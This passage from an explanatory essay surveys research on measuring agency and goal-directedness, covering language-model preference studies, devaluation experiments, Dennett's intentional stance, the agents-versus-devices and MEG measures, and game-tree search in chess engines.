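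However, if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, likewise. Training in a world where actions had different effects would have produced a different policy, but the policy doesn't adapt once training ends. On this view, such a system gets much of its goal-directedness from the process that made it.

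In a discussion of *Discovering Agents* on the forum LessWrong, a co-author extends the idea to animals. Humans would have evolved different spinal reflexes under different conditions, so a reflex owes its agency to evolution, much as the thermostat owes its agency to its designers. He hopes to define "proper agents", which adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. Humans would qualify, but ants probably would not quite. Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon shows why this distinction matters. Evolution may well have shaped pigeons to peck at signs of food because pecking usually feeds them, but pecking did not help this bird. To predict what a device will do tomorrow if its surroundings change, one needs to know whether the device itself adapts, whereas the process that created it matters more for predicting the next version.

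It is not always clear what counts as adapting. An engineer could add a rule to the thermostat that reverses the switch if the room has moved the wrong way for ten minutes. The thermostat would then cope with the cooling unit, but we could describe it either as changing its policy or as following a slightly longer policy all along. A critic in the same discussion similarly argues that before applying the definition to a physical system, someone has to decide which of its parts count as a policy. The author replies that watching the same situation many times gives a natural way to decide, because the policy is whatever stays fixed within a single run. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objects that people can change their whole policy after a single event.

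This ambiguity matters in practice for language-model agents. An agent's weights usually stay frozen while people use it, like the policy of a trained game-player. But if the agent reads that a command now does something different, it can issue another command instead. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the policy is the frozen network or the network's behaviour given that text. The second definition seems more useful here, since people also usually learn that something has changed by being told.

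### What language models say they prefer

To test whether a language model acts for the sake of outcomes, researchers need some idea of which outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. An outcome might be receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each option. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance that a model picks $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap $d$ between the two averages and on the combined variance $v$:

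$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \quad v = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2,$$

with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some of the preferences were probably unintended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

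Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two possible starting states and two possible end states. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20% of the time. If a model values a starting state for where it leads, its utility should be roughly

$$V(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,R(t),$$

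where $R(t)$ is the value of end state $t$. With a good ending worth 10 and a bad one worth 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. The researchers looked for the values of $R$ that best matched each model's stated preferences and measured the remaining error. The error shrank as models got larger. When they put unrealistic probabilities in place of the realistic ones, it stayed high, which suggests that the preferences track how events really lead to one another.

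This tests the belief half of the definition, but the models did not act to bring about an outcome. Nobody lowered the value of an outcome to see whether the value of the states leading to it fell too. A model could also have picked up rankings with this structure from its training text, since people generally write approvingly of things that lead to good results. In a further test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This connects the rankings to answers given in another format, but it does not show that the preferences guide anything else a model does.

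### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model performs better when success brings an outcome that matches its stated preferences. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's preferences, following Mazeika and colleagues, in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

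Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece in each of the 8,400 pairs was better, without seeing what was at stake.

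| What differed between the two prompts | Version expected to do better | How often it won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome that winning would fund | The model's preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard | With the plea | 76.8% |
| The role given to the model | "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or none | No outcome | 59.5% |

The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the models' work. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so an average advantage of more than about four percentage points over chance is unlikely. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The plea to try hard had a clear effect in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect the improvement. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they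 wrote an essay.

The preferences may still affect what the models do, despite this result. A model might treat the sponsor as fictional, or not expect a better essay to make the funding more likely. As Heyes and Dickinson warn about rats, a failure can mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. The models did write worse essays when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the stakes. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this may be a learned reaction to certain topics rather than concern for the outcome.

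The study is good evidence that a consistent ranking need not work as an incentive, but it does not show that such preferences never affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues, earlier in 2026, found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model's stated preference may therefore carry over to other decisions about the same subject without affecting how hard it works on other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models of the time because of the cost.

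### A devaluation experiment for machines

In the incentive study, the researchers offered each model a new reward for a task it could already do. A devaluation experiment would instead teach a system to earn an outcome and then take away that outcome's value. Schulz and Scheuber proposed such an experiment but did not run it. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, which people continue despite its unwanted results. Gillan and colleagues had trained people with obsessive-compulsive disorder to respond for certain outcomes, then told them that some of those outcomes were now worthless. The patients kept responding for the worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did.

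The machine version starts with identical copies of an agent that learns from reward. The experimenter trains one copy briefly, and another for a long time, on which response to each cue earns which outcome. The experimenter then devalues one outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. The agent gets no feedback during the test, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson withheld food.

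If the agent goes on responding, that alone does not reveal why. Its goal-directed control might be weak, perhaps because it has a poor record of which response earns what, or a strong habit might be overriding good control. Schulz and Scheuber list three checks that would come out differently:

| Check | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent keeps responding after both | It keeps responding only after long training |
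| Test which outcome each response earns | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | It still keeps responding | It stops |

They put most weight on silencing the pathway, because a language model might produce the other results by imitating what people have written about habits. As a further control, they would describe the training history to an untrained copy of the model. If that copy behaved the same way, the training would not have been needed to produce the behaviour.

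Silencing requires an agent whose habits occupy a separate part of the network, and researchers have built some that come close. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an agent from two connected networks and used training to push one of them towards simplicity. In a maze task with two possible goals, a cue indicated which one to reach. With both networks working, the agent reached the cued goal even when it was the one less common in training. When the researchers disabled the more complex network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal. This removed the goal-directed part, whereas Schulz and Scheuber would remove the habitual one, but the result shows that the two can be separated in a machine.

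Some experiments come close to one half of the design. Schulz and Scheuber report that, in an earlier preprint, pairs of identical copies of a small language model performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but in each pair only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. So the link between action and reward affected later learning, but this does not show that a model would stop acting once its actions made no difference.

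Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed the value of an option by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity. They derived the pattern from happy and unhappy passages. Seven models wrote passages about two imaginary zones with meaningless names, and the researchers added the pattern while a model processed the text about one zone. They then switched it off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. In the strictest version, the text was identical in every condition, and only the model's stored activity from reading it differed. A happier pattern made the model more likely to choose the zone it was paired with, and this effect was robust in five of the seven models.

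This shows that something like value can guide a choice without appearing in the text. But the models had not learned any action that earned the outcome. They chose by naming the zone, so they had no link between an action and its result to use. The effect was about as strong when the passages described somebody else's visit. Berg and Kaiser infer that the models attached the value to the zone and did not record how the visit had been for themselves.

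### A planner with an edited utility table

A simple planning program can pass a devaluation test immediately. Suppose a robot can take a left corridor to some apples or a right corridor to some bread. It has a map of where each corridor leads and a utility table in which apples are worth 10 and bread 6. Before each trip, it uses the map and table to compare the two corridors and takes the one with the higher value, so it goes left. If a programmer then changes the value of apples to zero, the robot goes right on the next trip, without further training or another trip down the left corridor. If somebody swaps the apples and bread and updates the map, the robot adapts to that too.

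A robot with stored values, by contrast, has learned from experience that going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6, but it keeps no record of why. Editing the table doesn't change those numbers, so the robot keeps turning left, like an overtrained rat. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a system needs extensive new learning to correct all the stored values that a change affects.

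They also describe a method that lies between the two, the successor representation. The system stores a prediction of which states it will reach, and combines it with the current values only when it has to decide. In this example, where each corridor leads to a single place, the value of an action $a$ is

$$Q(a) = \sum_s M(a,s)\,R(s),$$

where $M(a,s)$ is how much the system expects to be in state $s$ after taking $a$, and $R(s)$ is the current value of that state. When the value of apples drops to zero, the value of going left drops to zero with it, so this robot also turns right immediately. But if somebody swaps the apples and the bread, it has to relearn its predictions. Mugan and colleagues make the same point about animals: a system like this would pass a simple devaluation test quickly and adapt only slowly when actions came to have different consequences. So passing a devaluation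 test does not show that a system looked ahead when it acted. One also has to change the effects of its actions.

The planner passes both tests if it receives the new information. It also does better than the thermostat under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because nobody has to redesign it when its actions have new effects. The objection is that this shows only that the program redid its calculation after the programmer changed a number.

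But that the news came from outside is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Gillan and colleagues also devalued outcomes by telling people about the change, and nobody concluded that those who stopped responding had no goals. A better reason is that a person can doubt the news or go on wanting the thing anyway, while the planner can only accept the new value it is given. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria do not settle the matter either, because they set out the evidence needed to explain an action by belief and desire, and someone could still require more.

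It seems fair to call the planner's trips goal-directed in the psychologists' sense, because each trip depends on what it will lead to and on what that is now worth. A sceptic who says that this is "only" calculation needs to specify what is missing. One candidate is the ability to find out for oneself that something has lost its value. Adams and Dickinson's rats developed an aversion to the food that had made them ill, but a planner with a fixed table would go on fetching apples even if they started to jam the robot's gripper. However, the planning systems that Carvalho and colleagues describe can learn a model of reward as well as a map, so such a robot could learn to avoid the apples if its reward signal registered the jam. People would still have decided what the signal rewards, and a sceptic could require the system to be able to reconsider that too, but psychologists do not require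 this of rats.

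## Being best predicted as an agent

Someone who watches the robot fetch apples may still wonder whether it wants them or only calculates. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) set that question aside and started with the ways an observer can predict what a system will do. He later argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts its behaviour. If he is right, whether something is an agent depends on how well this kind of prediction works, which researchers can try to measure.

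### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a player wants to predict a chess computer's next move. She could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and trace the currents through its circuits using the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of calculation. She could take the design stance, assume that the machine works as its makers designed it, and follow the instructions in its program. Or she could take the intentional stance, treat it as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and expect it to make the best move she can find. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the instructions, so only the intentional stance was practical. Kasparov's later tactic of giving Deep Blue nothing concrete to calculate towards is closer to the design stance, because it relied on how chess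 computers of the time worked.

People also use the intentional stance on animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or training. The observer works out what the mouse ought to believe, given what it can see, and what it ought to want, given what mice need. She then predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

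In 1971, Dennett thought it didn't matter whether the chess computer really has beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well using the intentional strategy, which treats it as having beliefs and desires, is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

This seems to count far too many things as agents, but Dennett excludes those whose supposed beliefs and desires give an observer no predictive power. A lectern in a lecture room, for example, behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

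A thermostat only just qualifies. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Even these are barely about rooms, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it a camera to spot shivering people, taught it some geography and let it buy its own fuel, it would be harder to use for anything except heating, and saying that its beliefs were about heat would make more sense. Dennett sees no particular point at which real beliefs begin as such additions accumulate.

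### Whether the pattern is really there

One objection is that this makes agency a matter of taste, or even of ignorance, since an engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to talk about its beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as engineers don't need it for thermostats, so for the Martians, humans might seem to have no beliefs.

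Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone, but countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anybody looks for it. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would predict is an objective fact.

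Dennett (1991) made this more exact in *Real Patterns* with an idea from information theory. A picture of 900 dots might consist of runs of ten black dots alternating with runs of ten white ones, except for a few errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

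The intentional stance can greatly shorten a description. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, these cells could form a chess-playing computer. Someone could predict its next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move in her head. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less calculation.

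Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett describes one who uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, and another who uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both can get rich by betting on what comes next if they allow for their error rates, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see in human affairs.

Two people might explain the same woman's behaviour by different sets of beliefs and desires, and be right equally often but on different occasions. Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about which set she really has. So on his view, agency depends partly on the observer. But he shows that an observer cannot simply make up the answer, because most ways of ascribing beliefs and desires to a system would predict it badly.

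### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between these stances into a calculation that compares two families of hypotheses about a system. A "device" follows a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs. An "agent" has a goal and does what best serves it, apart from occasional mistakes. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because describing it as trying to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

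The method has three steps:

1. For each device in the first family, calculate how probable it makes the observed behaviour. Average these probabilities, giving each device a weight that reflects how plausible it was beforehand. Call the result $M_d$.
2. Do the same for the family of agents, averaging over possible goals. Call the result $M_g$.
3. Give the two families equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule, which in this case reduces to

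$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Averaging penalises a family that could have explained almost anything, because it spreads its probability over many behaviours that did not happen.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, along a path they had chosen. In the device family, each move depended only on the last move and what was in the cell ahead. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. In the agent family, the triangle had full information about the grid and headed for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each family assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

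| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Switched to another balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

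When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the gap of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent, or a probability of 99.9%. An observer who first thought that only one such object in a hundred was an agent would end up at about 90%. The prior therefore matters on a short path, but the evidence from a longer one would soon outweigh it.

The clumsy route to a balloon shows that the method does not treat poor performance as a lack of purpose. The random path shows that the method only compares two explanations, both of which can be bad. The path received a 92% probability of coming from a device, but guessing among the four moves would score 138.6, which is better than either family.

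The verdict also depends on what the families contain. The triangle that switched balloons counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change their goals. With fixed goals, the agent family scored 92.1, and the device family would have scored better. The method also could not test whether the triangle by the walls wanted to avoid them, because the only goals on the list were balloons.

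Including every possible computer program in the device family, with more weight on shorter ones, might avoid such choices, but a program in that family could then contain a planner and a goal, which would effectively make it an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because their agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, and almost anything might look like an agent. They propose to compensate with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective, since it reflects the observer's assumptions as well as the system's behaviour.

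### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising that function.

To use this definition, one needs to know what behaviour a goal predicts. Perfect pursuit would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse may still want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a system could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other way, which they call the maximum entropy policy (entropy is a measure of unpredictability). This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the predictive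 advantage of the best such policy over pure guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $\Pi_U$ is the set of maximum entropy policies for the utility function $U$. The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information a decision can depend on, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

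Suppose there is cheese either to the left or to the right of a mouse, which can see where it is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With a single decision, the maximum entropy policies all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The best prediction comes from $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives $2/(2 + \tfrac12) = 0.8$. The average logarithm of the probability that this policy assigns to what the mouse does is

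$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50,$$

while guessing gives $\ln \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, and 0.69 nats make one bit.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$. One that goes each way half the time scores zero.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

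The score doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility. This is an improvement on a simpler method that fixes $\beta$ at 1, which would predict that the mouse goes towards the cheese 88% of the time, or 98% if all the utilities were doubled. A mouse that always got the cheese would then seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour hadn't changed. The score does depend on how many decisions there are and how many options each one has. Ten perfect choices between two options score 6.9, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

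If the utility function is known, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with some value of $\beta$ and calculate the corresponding policy, working backwards from the last decision.
2. Compare the average utility that the real system obtains with the average that this policy would obtain.
3. Raise $\beta$ if the real system does better, lower it if it does worse, and repeat until the two match.
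4. Calculate how much better the final policy predicts the system's decisions than guessing does.

The mouse obtains an average utility of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. At $\beta = 0$ the policy obtains zero, so $\beta$ rises until it reaches $\ln 2$, where the policy obtains 0.6 as well. When there are several decisions, the value of an action must include what the system can do afterwards:

$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\!\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{d} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d)}\right].$$

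The second term is a softened version of the value of the best next action $d$. The policy then takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t}$.

If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm uses a small neural network to assign a utility to every state, and adjusts the network together with $\beta$ to improve the predictions. It may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound.

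MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row, and a wind that sometimes blows the system an extra square towards the cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. A larger goal area is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

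They also tested policies that made random errors. With an error rate of 0.1, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, although the algorithm that could choose its own utility function found one that scored 26.1. The true reward may have scored low because slips near a cliff lose a lot of reward, which lowered the policy's average reward and, with it, the matching value of $\beta$. If so, a low score can reflect random errors in a dangerous place, and it would help to measure ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do.

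### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, try the measure on awkward variations of the mouse example. The first has no cheese. Every way of moving then serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one looking for cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

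MacDermott and colleagues answer this objection well by proving that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. If the mouse's actions cannot change its utility, every policy obtains the same average utility. The most random policy, which picks moves at random, is then the only one in the set, and it predicts the mouse's moves no better than guessing. The same is true of a stone that is assigned the goal of getting cheese but cannot move.

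Rajcic and Søgaard point out that no behaviour could score above zero in such a grid, so a zero does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but putting the cheese back and testing the mouse again would solve the problem. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether the mouse affects its utility now depends on how someone models the situation, since going left and going right could count as different states with the same utility. The formula gives zero in either case, because every policy obtains the same average utility. But if the modeller lets utility depend on the side from which the mouse enters the hole, a mouse that always goes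 left gets the maximum score.

So the choice of variables matters a great deal, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The measure is more informative when applied to the effects of a system's actions.

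Rajcic and Søgaard also raise a harder objection, which is that they see no way to tell a goal with $n$ conditions from one with an extra condition added. Their tennis player might want to win or to win quickly. The mouse might likewise want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might or might not be satisfied with legal ownership.

The cliff experiment contains such a case. When the goal had four squares, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the true reward but 35.4 for the utility function that the algorithm found. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked more strongly directed at those squares than at the full goal for which it was optimal. As with the tennis player, an experimenter could distinguish the two goals by making the narrower one impossible, here by closing off the nearest squares. But MEG currently measures behaviour only in the situations that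 the system normally meets, and "Measuring Goal-Directedness" leaves such interventions to future work. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, include them in their definition of an agent.

The measure also has trouble separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. A system with a goal for next week must therefore also appear to have one for tomorrow. This helps a tester who cannot wait a week, but a high score for tomorrow's state does not show that the system wants that state for its own sake.

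Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Each mouse's decision now depends on the other's, which creates a loop in the causal diagram, and the measure doesn't allow loops. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

If the mice take turns or react to each other's previous moves, drawing each move as a separate event removes the loop. One can also hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, but the score then applies only to play against that opponent, and a mouse that bluffs well may look aimless to anyone who has misjudged what its opponent will do. This is a serious limitation for systems that mostly deal with people and other programs.

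Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents, but they do not object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of doubt to agency as a whole. It starts from a definition with four conditions and argues that applying each one first requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. It calls these four choices a reference frame.

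- **A boundary.** An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which one could count as part of the person or as part of the world. With a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers.
- **A source of action.** An agent must produce its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. But whether a causal analysis finds an agent can depend on which variables the analyst includes.
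- **A goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output might have the goal of giving that output, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** An agent must adjust what it does to what it observes. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but it also never changes, because the same input always gives the same output.

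The earlier examples support this. For Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat's status as an agent depends on whether the boundary drawn around it includes the process that created it. Orseau and colleagues classed the triangle that switched balloons as an agent or a device depending on which goals they allowed. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, though, and they do not yet have a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof.

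Measuring agency can still be useful even though the result depends on a frame of reference. Speed depends on one too, and a police officer can still measure how fast a car is going relative to the road. For agency, the frame consists of the boundary, the variables, the possible goals and the alternative explanations. A score is incomplete unless researchers state these, so that anybody can repeat the calculation and get the same number.

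The comparison with speed is still too reassuring in one respect, because a formula converts speeds from one frame to another and nobody has one for agency. Dennett made a similar point about the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had compared rival interpretations of a person's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Two interpretations can lead to different predictions about what the person will do, whereas switching temperature scales never changes the prediction about whether water will freeze.

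This also suggests a way to choose between frames. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but add that one might prefer frames that predict or explain more. By that standard, some frames are better than others. The frame in which a lectern wants to stay put is legitimate, but it predicts nothing new. Calculating the score in several reasonable frames is a sensible precaution. If a system looks like an agent in all of them, the result depends more on the system than on the frame. If the verdict changes, as it does for the thermostat, the question needs to be more specific.

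### What a chess engine scores

A chess engine should score very highly on any of these measures. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance can usually eliminate about 90% of the legal moves. Suppose there are 30 legal moves in each position and the engine always plays one of the three that look sensible. Someone who assigns equal probability to those three does better than guessing uniformly among the legal moves by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per move, or 92 nats over a game in which the engine makes 40 moves. Predicting every move correctly with certainty would give the maximum gain of $40 \ln 30 \approx 136$ nats.

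Under the method of Orseau and colleagues, ten such moves would give odds of ten billion to one in favour of an agent if the best device hypothesis could only guess among legal moves. In practice, simple rules such as "recapture when possible" would predict the moves better than guessing, so the odds would grow more slowly. Nobody can calculate the exact MEG score for winning at chess, because that would require working backwards from the end of every possible game. The score would also fall short of the maximum wherever several moves are equally good.

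The prediction also depends on the observer's skill. As Dennett noted, a person who plays worse than the machine may be unable to find the move it will choose, but she can still safely bet that it will win. To predict its individual moves, she would need help from another strong engine, which would probably search through many continuations. The algorithm for MEG likewise plans ahead to work out how a system with a given goal would behave. The measurement therefore involves planning by the observer, but the system she observes need not plan at all.

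The formula for MEG uses only how likely the system is to make each move in each position, so two engines that play identically get the same score, even if one compares millions of continuations and the other answers at once. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and one of their own examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without the tree search it normally runs with. Describing the network as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is a very short description. That is a strong reason to take the intentional stance towards the network, although it only reacts.

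Dennett took it as established that people's behaviour follows the pattern of beliefs and desires, but he treated the claim that a similar pattern exists in the machinery of their brains as a separate scientific hypothesis. He thought some version of this hypothesis would prove correct, because he could not see how else a brain of limited size could produce such varied behaviour. However, he did not think that success in predicting people was enough to prove it.

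## Search, and answers stored in advance

An engine that searches and one that answers immediately may play alike in ordinary games, so an experimenter who can see only their behaviour has to find conditions in which this difference changes how they play.

Search requires a set of possible moves, a way to work out the position that follows each move (its successor), an evaluation that scores positions, and a rule for when to stop. The A* algorithm from the maze experiments has all four. It scores a partial route by adding the length so far to an estimate of the remaining length. A chess program also has to consider the opponent's replies.

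### A small game tree

Suppose a game allows three moves in every position, and a program looks four plies ahead. (A ply is one move by one player.) The program moves first and third, and its opponent second and fourth, so there are $3^4 = 81$ end positions. The program scores these and works backwards. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes the reply that is worst for itself, and where it is to move, it takes the best option. If $e(s)$ is the evaluation of an end position and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, the value of a position is

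$$V(s) = \begin{cases} e(s) & \text{at an end position,} \\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the program is to move,} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move.} \end{cases}$$

The program can skip many of the 81 evaluations. Suppose it has already found a third-ply move that guarantees a score of 5. It then tries another move, and the first reply it examines leads to a score of 3. The opponent could choose that reply, so the new move is worth at most 3, and the program can ignore the two remaining replies. Skipping replies in this way is called pruning, and it never changes the final value.

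At best, pruning leaves 17 evaluations. To establish that the starting position is worth exactly 5, say, the program has to show two things. It can get at least 5, which requires one good move at each of its own turns, checked against every reply: $1 \times 3 \times 1 \times 3 = 9$ end positions. And the opponent can hold it to 5, which requires one good reply to each of the program's moves: $3 \times 1 \times 3 \times 1 = 9$. The line in which both sides play their best moves appears in both sets, so the total is $9 + 9 - 1 = 17$. With $b$ moves per position and an even number of plies $d$, the minimum is

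$$2\,b^{d/2} - 1.$$

The program reaches this minimum only if it examines the best moves first. With the worst ordering, it evaluates all 81. Either way it gets the same value, so someone who sees only the move can't tell how much the program searched.

### What speed added to Deep Blue

A rough calculation shows why Deep Blue's speed mattered in chess. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a search through six moves by each side, or twelve plies, has around $5 \times 10^{17}$ end positions. Perfect pruning would cut this to about 1.5 billion. Deep Blue examined about 100 million positions a second, so it would have needed about 15 seconds. A machine a thousand times slower would have needed four hours. Without pruning, Deep Blue would have needed about 170 years. These figures are rough because no program orders its moves perfectly and Deep Blue followed some lines much further than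 others.

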